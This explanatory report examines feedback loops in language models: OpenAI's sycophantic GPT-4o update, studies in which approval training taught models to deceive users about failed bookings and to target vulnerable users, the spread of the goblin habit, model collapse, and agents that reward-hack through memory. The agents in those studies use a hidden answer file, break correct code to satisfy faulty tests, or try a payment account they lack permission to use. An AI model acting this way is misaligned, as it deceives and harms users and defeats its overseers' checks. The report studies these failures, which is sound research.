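OpenAI first trains a model on large amounts of text and then on examples of good answers. The model then writes answers to many prompts, and each answer receives several scores, called reward signals, which training uses to make some outputs more likely and others less. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

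The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In simplified form, the total reward became

total reward = primary signal + w × thumbs signal

where w is the weight on the new signal. Suppose a candid answer about the cafe scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Without the new signal, the candid answer leads by 0.2. Once w is above 0.4, the flattering answer has the higher total, and training makes flattery more likely. The primary signal still favours candour, but it no longer determines which answer wins.

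OpenAI similarly believed that the update's changes had together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal had seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

The update also changed ChatGPT's memory and added fresher data. OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately and then combines them. Suppose the candid answer's total starts 0.20 above the flattering answer's, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.08. Each change would pass its own test, because the candid answer would still lead by 0.12, but all three together would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04.

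OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and did not publish the model's weights or a test of each combination. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation from inside the company, that training had put too much emphasis on exchanges users liked.

OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory feature made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Later evidence makes a broad effect more plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation containing a different person's details also raised it, while long neutral text lowered it slightly. They did not test ChatGPT's memory feature.

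### What each check found

| Check | What it examined | Result | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | No launch test measured sycophancy |
| Expert testing | Conversations with experienced staff | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | Sycophancy was not on the list of things to look for, and managers overruled the unease |
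| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions | Flattery needs no malicious user |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return each day | All of these can rise with flattery |

Separate tests of each change missed the problem because the changes interacted. OpenAI ran the later checks on the finished model, so the interaction does not explain why they also missed it. To catch the problem, those checks would have needed to measure sycophancy.

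The A/B test was also a poor check on this update because it used thumbs feedback, which the update had been trained to increase. A higher thumbs score could mean better answers or more flattering ones. Krueger and colleagues had described the same kind of ambiguity in click predictors' scores.

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer test might have exposed the problem if users had tired of the flattery, as people gradually learned to ignore Google's poor adverts. But test users were returning more often, so a longer test might also have given favourable results. The flattery was visible in single replies, so rating a sample of them for it would probably have revealed the problem on the first day.

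The test users' approval is also consistent with the public anger that followed, because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. An update that pleased 99% of them would still have displeased five million people.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning than the one in OpenAI's account. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the new version too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Employees set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the problem. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' impressions because the numbers were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had named a specific fault that none of the numbers measured, although a company that stopped every update its testers felt uneasy about would lose some good ones.

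The rollback restored a version from late March that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so it can miss gradual change. If five successive updates each raised the share of flattering replies by 3 percentage points, each test would show a rise of only 3 points, although the total would be 15. A holdout group of users kept on the oldest version would reveal the full rise.

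### Training on simulated and real approval

Researchers had produced more extreme versions of this failure in simulation the year before. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on approval from users simulated by other language models in four settings.

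| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

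The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. At first, the model could exploit every simulated user's approval, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made only 2% of users in the therapy setting reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice.

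Averages would hide such behaviour. Even if a model went from never giving harmful replies to the vulnerable 2% of users to always giving them, the rate across all users would rise by only 2 percentage points, and average approval would go up. When 2% of users were vulnerable, Williams and colleagues found no difference between the trained model and the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

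Attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but raised the model's scores on the public tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, however, this filtering led the model to stop lying about bookings and instead discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

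The experiment shows that these failures can happen but does not measure how common they are among real users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. The model was far weaker than those of 2026, although harmful behaviour also increased in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Most training covered only one or two exchanges. In exploratory runs with up to ten, training became unstable and harm did not increase much further, so the experiment provides little evidence about manipulation over long conversations.

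Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested similar training on users of Meta's chatbot. They trained a program to predict which replies would receive a heart reaction, used its predictions as a reward signal, and compared three weights for that signal in an A/B test. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
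|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | Up 9.7% | Down 4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | Up 28% | Down 16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell. Users often give a heart to a friendly farewell, so the model with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished talking. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. ChatGPT's testers, in contrast, had complained of a model that was too eager to keep talking. A forecaster could have expected training on approval to distort both chatbots, but could not have predicted how without knowing which replies users rewarded.

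Han and colleagues also scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and the predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions seen in live tests. This suggests that a company can forecast some user reactions accurately before release. The researchers warn that slow outcomes, such as whether people keep using the chatbot, can be much harder to predict. Their program was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, so its forecasts of hearts are little guide to whether replies are factual.

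### The dispute over where sycophancy comes from

Many researchers attribute sycophancy to preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a mathematical account. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a user's false claim gets one reward and every answer that corrects it gets another. Then

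odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(pressure × reward gap)

The reward gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and pressure is how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose the model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time before training, and the gap is 1. Agreement rises to 40% at a pressure of 1 and 65% at a pressure of 2. With a gap of −1, it falls to 8% at a pressure of 1. If the model is reliable on the subject and starts at 1%, a gap of 1 raises agreement to only about 3% at a pressure of 1.

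Whether agreement rises or falls can also depend on the pressure. Suppose all corrections get a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing answers get 0 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, get 3. Agreeing answers then have an average reward of 0.3, lower than that of corrections. At a pressure of 0.5, agreement falls from 20% to 17%, but at a pressure of 2 it rises to 58%, because strong training favours the few charming answers. A developer who tried the reward signal with light training would wrongly forecast that agreement would also fall under strong training.

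Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in publicly available reward models, using questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. On about 30–40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward. When the researchers generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose with the number of answers on these questions and fell on the rest. The mathematics assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so real training may deviate from it.

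The source of the gap is less certain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human choices and found only a weak preference for agreeable answers, often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But in votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, the more agreeable answer won more often, by 23 percentage points, when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. The margin was −2 points in a dataset designed to collect diverse values. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is greatest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

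In studies of open models, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, much of the sycophancy appears before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three such models before and after preference training. The table shows the change in sycophancy during that stage, in percentage points.

| What the test measured | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
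|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when challenged | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| Flattering or indirect personal advice | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

The models' sycophancy scores before this stage were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Earlier training on example answers had changed the scores much more, raising the personal advice score by 27 to 35 points.

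*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion about OLMo 3. The rate at which the model abandoned a correct answer rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. The results probably differ partly because Blank and colleagues used a single short challenge, while Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals. Under those rebuttals, the model was already giving up about 60% of its correct answers before preference training.

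The preference data contained no obvious sycophancy. In about half of the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a small model wrote the rejected one. In separate tests, the large model gave way to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on the difference between their answers passed on this tendency, even when the answers had nothing to do with users' challenges. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate at which the trained model gave way fell to 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs did not help. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also reports little sign of sycophancy in the data, and only a slight improvement after removing 30,000 pairs.

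A developer could nevertheless have forecast the result by testing the two models that wrote the answers, which would have been more informative than reading the answers. Across 15 pairs of such models, the log ratio of their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models.

One attempt to reconcile the findings distinguishes deferring to claims in a question from dropping a stated answer when the user objects. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Every model deferred to claims in the question before any training as an assistant, but dropping a stated answer mostly appeared afterwards. However, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that in most of the model families it covers, both behaviours appeared before assistant training,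 which then strengthened or weakened them.

These disagreements are only partly relevant to the April update. Early training may explain why GPT-4o tended to flatter users, and perhaps why the March version did too. It is less likely to explain the sudden increase in flattery in April, because OpenAI's updates mainly changed the later stages of training. The studies also cover small open models, so their percentages don't apply to GPT-4o.

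### What OpenAI could have foreseen

The risk of sycophancy was well known. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher described it in 2021 and that Anthropic, a rival company, had a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's rules discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its launch process did not include sycophancy tests. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that a public test might have missed flattery aimed at a few users, but the April fault affected ordinary conversations, so even a simple test would probably have found it.

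The direction of the change was also foreseeable, since rewarding approval is likely to favour agreeable answers. Training a model to be friendlier carries a similar risk. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11 points when users stated a belief. That study appeared after the update, so OpenAI could not have used its figures.

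The size of the change in sycophancy was harder to foresee because it depended on the weights, on how the update's changes combined, and on how users rewarded particular replies. But OpenAI staff could have measured the finished model's sycophancy directly before launch, so they did not need to predict it from theory.

Changes in how people used ChatGPT were another problem. OpenAI wrote that deeply personal advice had become a common use, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Some of this change may have been induced shift, since a warmer chatbot with a better memory encourages more personal conversations. Flattery does more harm when someone asks whether to leave a spouse than when they ask about a poem. A test set built from the previous year's conversations would have contained too few personal ones. OpenAI could still have noticed the change as it happened, but Hill and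 Valentino-DeVries report that it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, which are relevant to the effects of chatbot use over weeks.

### The promised changes

OpenAI promised several changes to its testing and release process. Some left public evidence.

| Promise | What is known |
|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the launch process | OpenAI published results for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
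| Improve offline and A/B tests | Early A/B tests of GPT-5 measured sycophancy in real replies, and a test for emotional reliance followed by October |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch, even when A/B results look good | GPT-5's improved scores did not put this to the test |
| Give more weight to hands-on testing | Test scores cannot show how managers weighed testers' views |
| Let users choose a personality | Available by late 2025 |

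OpenAI also promised an optional early testing phase for some updates, and release notes listing known limitations, even for subtle updates. GPT-5's test results don't show whether it kept either promise. OpenAI tightened its release rules again in 2026.

The evidence on sycophancy itself is encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an offline test, where lower scores are better, in which the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. GPT-4o had itself drawn complaints, so these reductions may partly reflect a high starting point.

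OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. This works against the pressure from user approval, but it also trains the model to do well on the score itself. If the same kind of automated grader produces both the training score and the test score, the model may reduce the flattery that the grader recognises and keep subtler forms. Ratings by people who had no part in designing the training score would be a better check.

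OpenAI later added tests for related behaviour, including one for emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes these tests and a 3 October update, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

OpenAI still had commercial reasons to value users' approval. Later in October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

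## Model outputs that return as training data or as context

From November 2025, ChatGPT's answers mentioned goblins more and more often, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward signal and to the company's use of model-written answers as training examples. The reward came from an attempt to give the model a personality, not from users' ratings as in the GPT-4o update a year earlier.

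### How the goblins multiplied

ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities. One of them, Nerdy, had instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension, and a reward signal trained the model in that style. OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. The reward signal favoured playful answers.
2. Some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins or gremlins.
3. The model began to mention them more often in the answers it wrote during training.
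4. The company used model-written answers as examples in a later stage of training.
5. Those examples made the habit stronger.

The evidence for the reward's role is good. OpenAI compared answers to the same task and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as other answers.

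The other third of the goblin mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only to Nerdy answers. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, but the absolute increases were very different. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers with a goblin rose from 2% to 8%, the share of other answers with one would rise from about 0.03% to 0.1%.

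There is less evidence that reusing the answers spread the habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Both findings are consistent with the loop, but separating the effect of reuse from that of the reward would require comparing models trained with and without those examples.

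### What a late discovery costs

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had happened to notice the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. In this first measurement, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem especially alarming at the time.

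A larger rise with GPT-5.4 prompted an analysis that traced it to the Nerdy personality, which OpenAI retired in mid-March 2026. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed it mentioning goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

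A simple calculation shows why the delay matters. If a habit grows by a factor g with each version, and d further versions are already in training when the developer finds the cause, then

peak level = level at discovery × gᵈ

Suppose the habit doubles with each version and the developer finds the cause when it has reached 8 times its original level. If one more version is already in training, the habit will peak at 16 times. To keep the peak at 8, the developer would have to act at 4, when the evidence is weaker. If the habit grows by only 10% per version, the same delay raises the peak only slightly, from 8 to 8.8.

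Delay also makes it hard to judge whether a fix worked. Anyone who used GPT-5.5 to assess the March changes would have concluded that they had failed, but the changes came too late to affect that model.

Nobody could reasonably have predicted goblins in particular. But a developer could have expected that rewarding a writing style would accidentally favour some words, and could have compared the vocabulary of high-scoring and low-scoring answers before release. OpenAI made that comparison only after it had particular words to look for.

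### How rare subjects disappear

Training on model-written text can also make things disappear. Developers take much of their training text from the web, where models now write a good deal of the content. After correcting for detection errors, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. In August 2026, it was about 12% on the most central sites, those with the most links from other well-linked sites, and about 28% on the least central.

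Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied series of models in which each learns from the output of the one before. In what they call model collapse, the models first lose rare content, and later their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

Chance alone can cause this. Imagine 1,000 stories, of which 900 are about dogs and 100 are each about a different rare subject, such as otters. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new stories, and the next model trains only on those. The probability that none of the new stories is about otters is

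0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The next model cannot write an otter story if its training data contains none. On average, 37 of the 100 rare subjects have vanished after one round, 53 after two and 84 after ten. A forecaster can predict these totals well but cannot tell which subjects will survive.

The 16 or so rare subjects that survive ten rounds have about six stories each, so the expected number of stories on rare subjects is still 100. A test that counted only the stories not about dogs would therefore not detect the lost subjects. Late collapse, in which every story is on the same subject, would typically take hundreds of rounds.

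Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, OPT-125m, which is very small by current standards. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers generated the text by searching for likely continuations, which probably removed unusual wording faster than random sampling would have. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

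### Keeping the old data

Developers can keep their old data when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive small language models, with up to 125 million parameters, on a collection of children's stories. The models got steadily worse when new model-written data replaced the old data in each round, but later models were as good as the first or better when the new data was added to everything collected so far.

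They also worked out the error exactly for a simple linear model. If the data are replaced, every round adds the same amount of squared error. If the data accumulate, the batch in round n is only 1/n of the total, so its random error moves the model 1/n as far and adds 1/n² as much squared error as the first round did. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of its value after one round.

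| Training data | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output only | 10 | 100 |
| Latest model's output only, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data plus all output so far | 1.55 | 1.63 |

More model-written data slows the damage, then, but does not put a limit on it.

The experiments are less reassuring about rare content. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on accumulated data, the error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" children's stories used in the language experiments, so those experiments provide little evidence about how well human writing survives.

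### Hardt's conditions for language models

Hardt extended his analysis of stable signals to language models. Real text is the stable signal, and the model's own output is the feedback. If P* is the distribution of words in real text, Pₜ is the current model's distribution and λ is the share of model-written text in the new training data, then

Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ

Here λ is the feedback strength, so each round multiplies the remaining gap by λ, as with predicted watch time. Even a small, steady supply of real text is therefore enough to close the gap eventually.

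The gap can still close if the share of real text shrinks over time, provided the sum of the shares grows without limit. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a tenth of the original gap is left after nine rounds, and the gap keeps closing. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the gap never closes.

If developers keep all past data, the gap closes more slowly. When each round adds equal amounts of real and model-written text, cutting the gap to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds. Keeping past data therefore limits random error but also preserves old mistakes, so developers have good reason to filter them out instead of waiting for new text to dilute them.

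This analysis assumes unlimited data in every round, so nothing can vanish by chance. Under that assumption, a model trained only on its own output would not change, whereas the story collection loses 37 subjects in the first round. Real text also helps the story collection, because it can bring a lost subject back. If 100 of every 1,000 stories are new human ones, a vanished subject has roughly a 10% chance of returning in each round.

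### Where the dispute stands

The disagreement is partly about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% model-written data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Both results can hold at once, since an error that levels off neither grows without limit nor keeps falling.

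Researchers widely agree on the extreme case, in which models train only on model-written data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is then inevitable, and that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) qualifies the first conclusion. It studies networks of models that learn from one another, and finds that a model trained entirely on another's output need not collapse if that other model learns only from stable sources.

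Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare content but not to fail catastrophically, and they consider it unclear how much will be lost or how fast. That seems the best reading of the evidence. Language models have continued to improve while AI text has spread across the web, which counts against a general collapse. But better average performance could hide the loss of rare subjects, just as the count of stories not about dogs hid such a loss.

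None of these results would have predicted the goblins. In the story example, what disappears is random, whereas OpenAI's reward signal pushed every round in the same direction. The later stages of training also use far less text than the first, and developers choose much of it, so a large store of human writing on the web offers little protection there.

### Feedback through the context

A model's output can also influence the same model later without any training, when it returns in the context, the text that the model receives with each request. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent (a program in which a language model takes actions by itself) tasked with increasing engagement on Twitter. The agent may reread its earlier posts and make them more controversial, which increases both engagement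 and toxicity.

In-context reward hacking occurs when a model, while in use, pursues a stated or implied goal and causes harmful side effects. It can happen through output refinement, in which the model keeps revising what it produces, such as posts, or through policy refinement, in which the model changes how it goes about the task. For instance, an agent whose payment fails might try another account that it has no permission to use.

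Pan and colleagues argue that tests on fixed datasets miss the worst of this behaviour. The prompts are written before the agent acts, so they cannot contain the replies or error messages that its actions will produce. If each post were 10% more hostile than the last, the second would seem much like the first, but the twenty-first would be 6.7 times as hostile, and a test of single posts would miss that increase.

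### Tests on newer models

Many agents now keep a memory of past tasks and consult it before starting a new one. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models with fixed weights such a memory, containing only experience from harmless tasks. All seven became more likely to carry out harmful requests. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful web requests that succeeded.

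| Model | Before | With memories | With extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The content of the memories therefore caused the harm. Zhao and colleagues explain that records of completed tasks encourage an agent to act and contain nothing about when to refuse. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse some harmless requests.

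*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in a coding agent. After three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, with its own strategy notes in context, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4%. Telling it to treat the notes only as references raised the rate to 66.9%.

They also simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. A forecaster might have foreseen that an agent with access to its ratings would learn something like this, but the timing depended on one customer. This was a single simulation with ten questions per test, so although it shows that sudden changes can happen,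 it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves. Leading models of 2025 often repeated whatever had earned good ratings at the expense of the user or the business, though GPT-5 did so least. None of the models made these harmful choices without the memories.

An agent that has found a shortcut tends to keep using it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five models play ten word games in a row, with a file containing the answer hidden on the computer. Two never used the file. The other three often needed several games to find it, but after using it once they almost always used it again. A one-game test would have missed much of this. Wrong feedback can have a similar effect in programming, where *COBALT* (2026) reports that recent models still break correct code to satisfy faulty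 tests.

The same mechanism can be useful. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent that stored corrections and the results of its earlier attempts. Using Mistral Large, the agent succeeded 2.6 times as often as a version with a fixed store of documents, without any change to the model's weights.

### Months and minutes

About five months passed between the first measurement of the goblin habit and GPT-5.5. Researchers usually measure loops through context in steps rather than time. Zhao and colleagues tested their agents every 20 steps and found that most of the harm appeared early and that the agents did not recover. At two minutes each, 20 steps would take 40 minutes and the service agent's 60 rounds would take two hours.

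| | Through training | Through context |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a clear change | Months | Minutes or hours for a busy agent |
| Who is affected | Everyone who uses the new model | Users of agents that share the memory |
| How to undo it | Change the training and wait for the next version | Correct or delete the memory |

A fast loop leaves staff little time to step in, but it is easier to study before release. A developer can run an agent through 100 simulated customers in an afternoon, repeat the test many times, and count how often the agent goes wrong, but nobody can test five generations of a large model this way.

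The two loops can also connect. With its instruction in Codex, OpenAI used the context to suppress a habit the model had learned in training. Material from an agent's context can also reach training, because deleting the agent's memory does not delete the posts it has already published, and a later model may train on them.

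## What weeks of chatbot use do to users

People who talk to a chatbot every day may come to like it more or like it less, confide in it, or ask it for advice they used to get from friends. A test that lasts one conversation can't measure these changes, but researchers have recently published trials that followed users for five days to a month.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible long-term effects of chatbots into four kinds. It counts an effect as long-term if it grows, or only appears, with continued use.

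| Kind | Possible effects | Why one conversation may not reveal them |
|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional | Attachment to the chatbot, dependence that crowds out other people | Bonds and habits form through repetition |
| Cognitive | Lost skills, too much trust | Skills fade through lack of practice |
| Beliefs and values | Reinforced delusions, converging opinions, slow persuasion, changed goals | Each step is small |
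| Clinical | New or worse mental health problems, compulsive use | Escalation is visible only across many conversations |

The list covers risks, so it has no row for benefits. Most of the trials so far concern the first row.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, report five studies with 3,075 people. In the longest, they randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to one of four groups for three weeks. One group talked to a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed their views, one to a chatbot that took no side, and one to a chatbot that challenged them. The fourth had no chatbot. Each person with a chatbot had 12 conversations on personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

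Participants rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to ask their chatbot for personal advice, and did the same for close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. That difference is 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the neutral group to about its 58th percentile.

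People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 points against 5.70 in the neutral group. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

The evidence for the change in advice-seeking is stronger than the evidence for the change in satisfaction, which the researchers had planned only as an exploratory measure. Advice-seeking was one of their four main outcomes. The groups did not differ detectably on the other three: how well people felt others understood them, how willing they were to accept that they might be wrong, and how favourably they compared themselves with the average person.

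Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the sycophantic chatbot changed what people compared their friends with. In the neutral group, people felt that others understood them better than the chatbot did, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because they did not vary the comparison itself.

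These chatbots probably differed from each other more than most commercial products do. Both ran on GPT-4o, but the researchers instructed one to agree and used a second step to strip affirming language from the other's replies.

In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, for three exchanges each, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

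### Whom people want to confide in

A preference for chatbots over people can also change quickly. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026), people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their preference. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

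This gap of almost 25 percentage points comes mostly from a change in the group that talked to a person. According to the paper's counts, about 68% of the AI group and about 62% of the human group had preferred an AI before the conversation. Talking to the AI barely changed its group's total, while talking to a person moved the other group about 17 points towards people. This comparison is rough because the question's wording changed slightly between the two occasions. A likely reason for the shift towards people is that participants found the stranger much less judgmental than they had expected.

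Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI. They analysed 981 people who used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after the month, participants chose whom they would prefer to talk to about personal issues, and could choose both a chatbot and a human.

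| Type of conversation | Chose AI, before and after | Change | Chose a human, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | +11.6 points | 82.6% → 72.3% | −10.3 points |
| Open choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | +9.5 points | 80.5% → 75.1% | −5.4 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | −1.2 points | 83.1% → 81.6% | −1.5 points |

These changes are in percentage points. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper by some of the same researchers, gives the changes for personal conversations as an 11.6% increase and a 10.3% decrease. In relative terms, the share who chose AI grew by 37% and the share who chose a human fell by 12%. Even after a month of personal conversations, far more people chose a human than chose AI.

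Everyone in the study chatted daily, but the non-personal group did not change, which suggests that the topic mattered more than daily use itself. Participants who could choose any topic clearly shifted towards AI, but their shift away from humans was not significantly larger than the non-personal group's. The analysis covers 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because many others missed daily tasks or surveys. If people who disliked confiding in a chatbot were more likely to drop out, the study overstates the shift.

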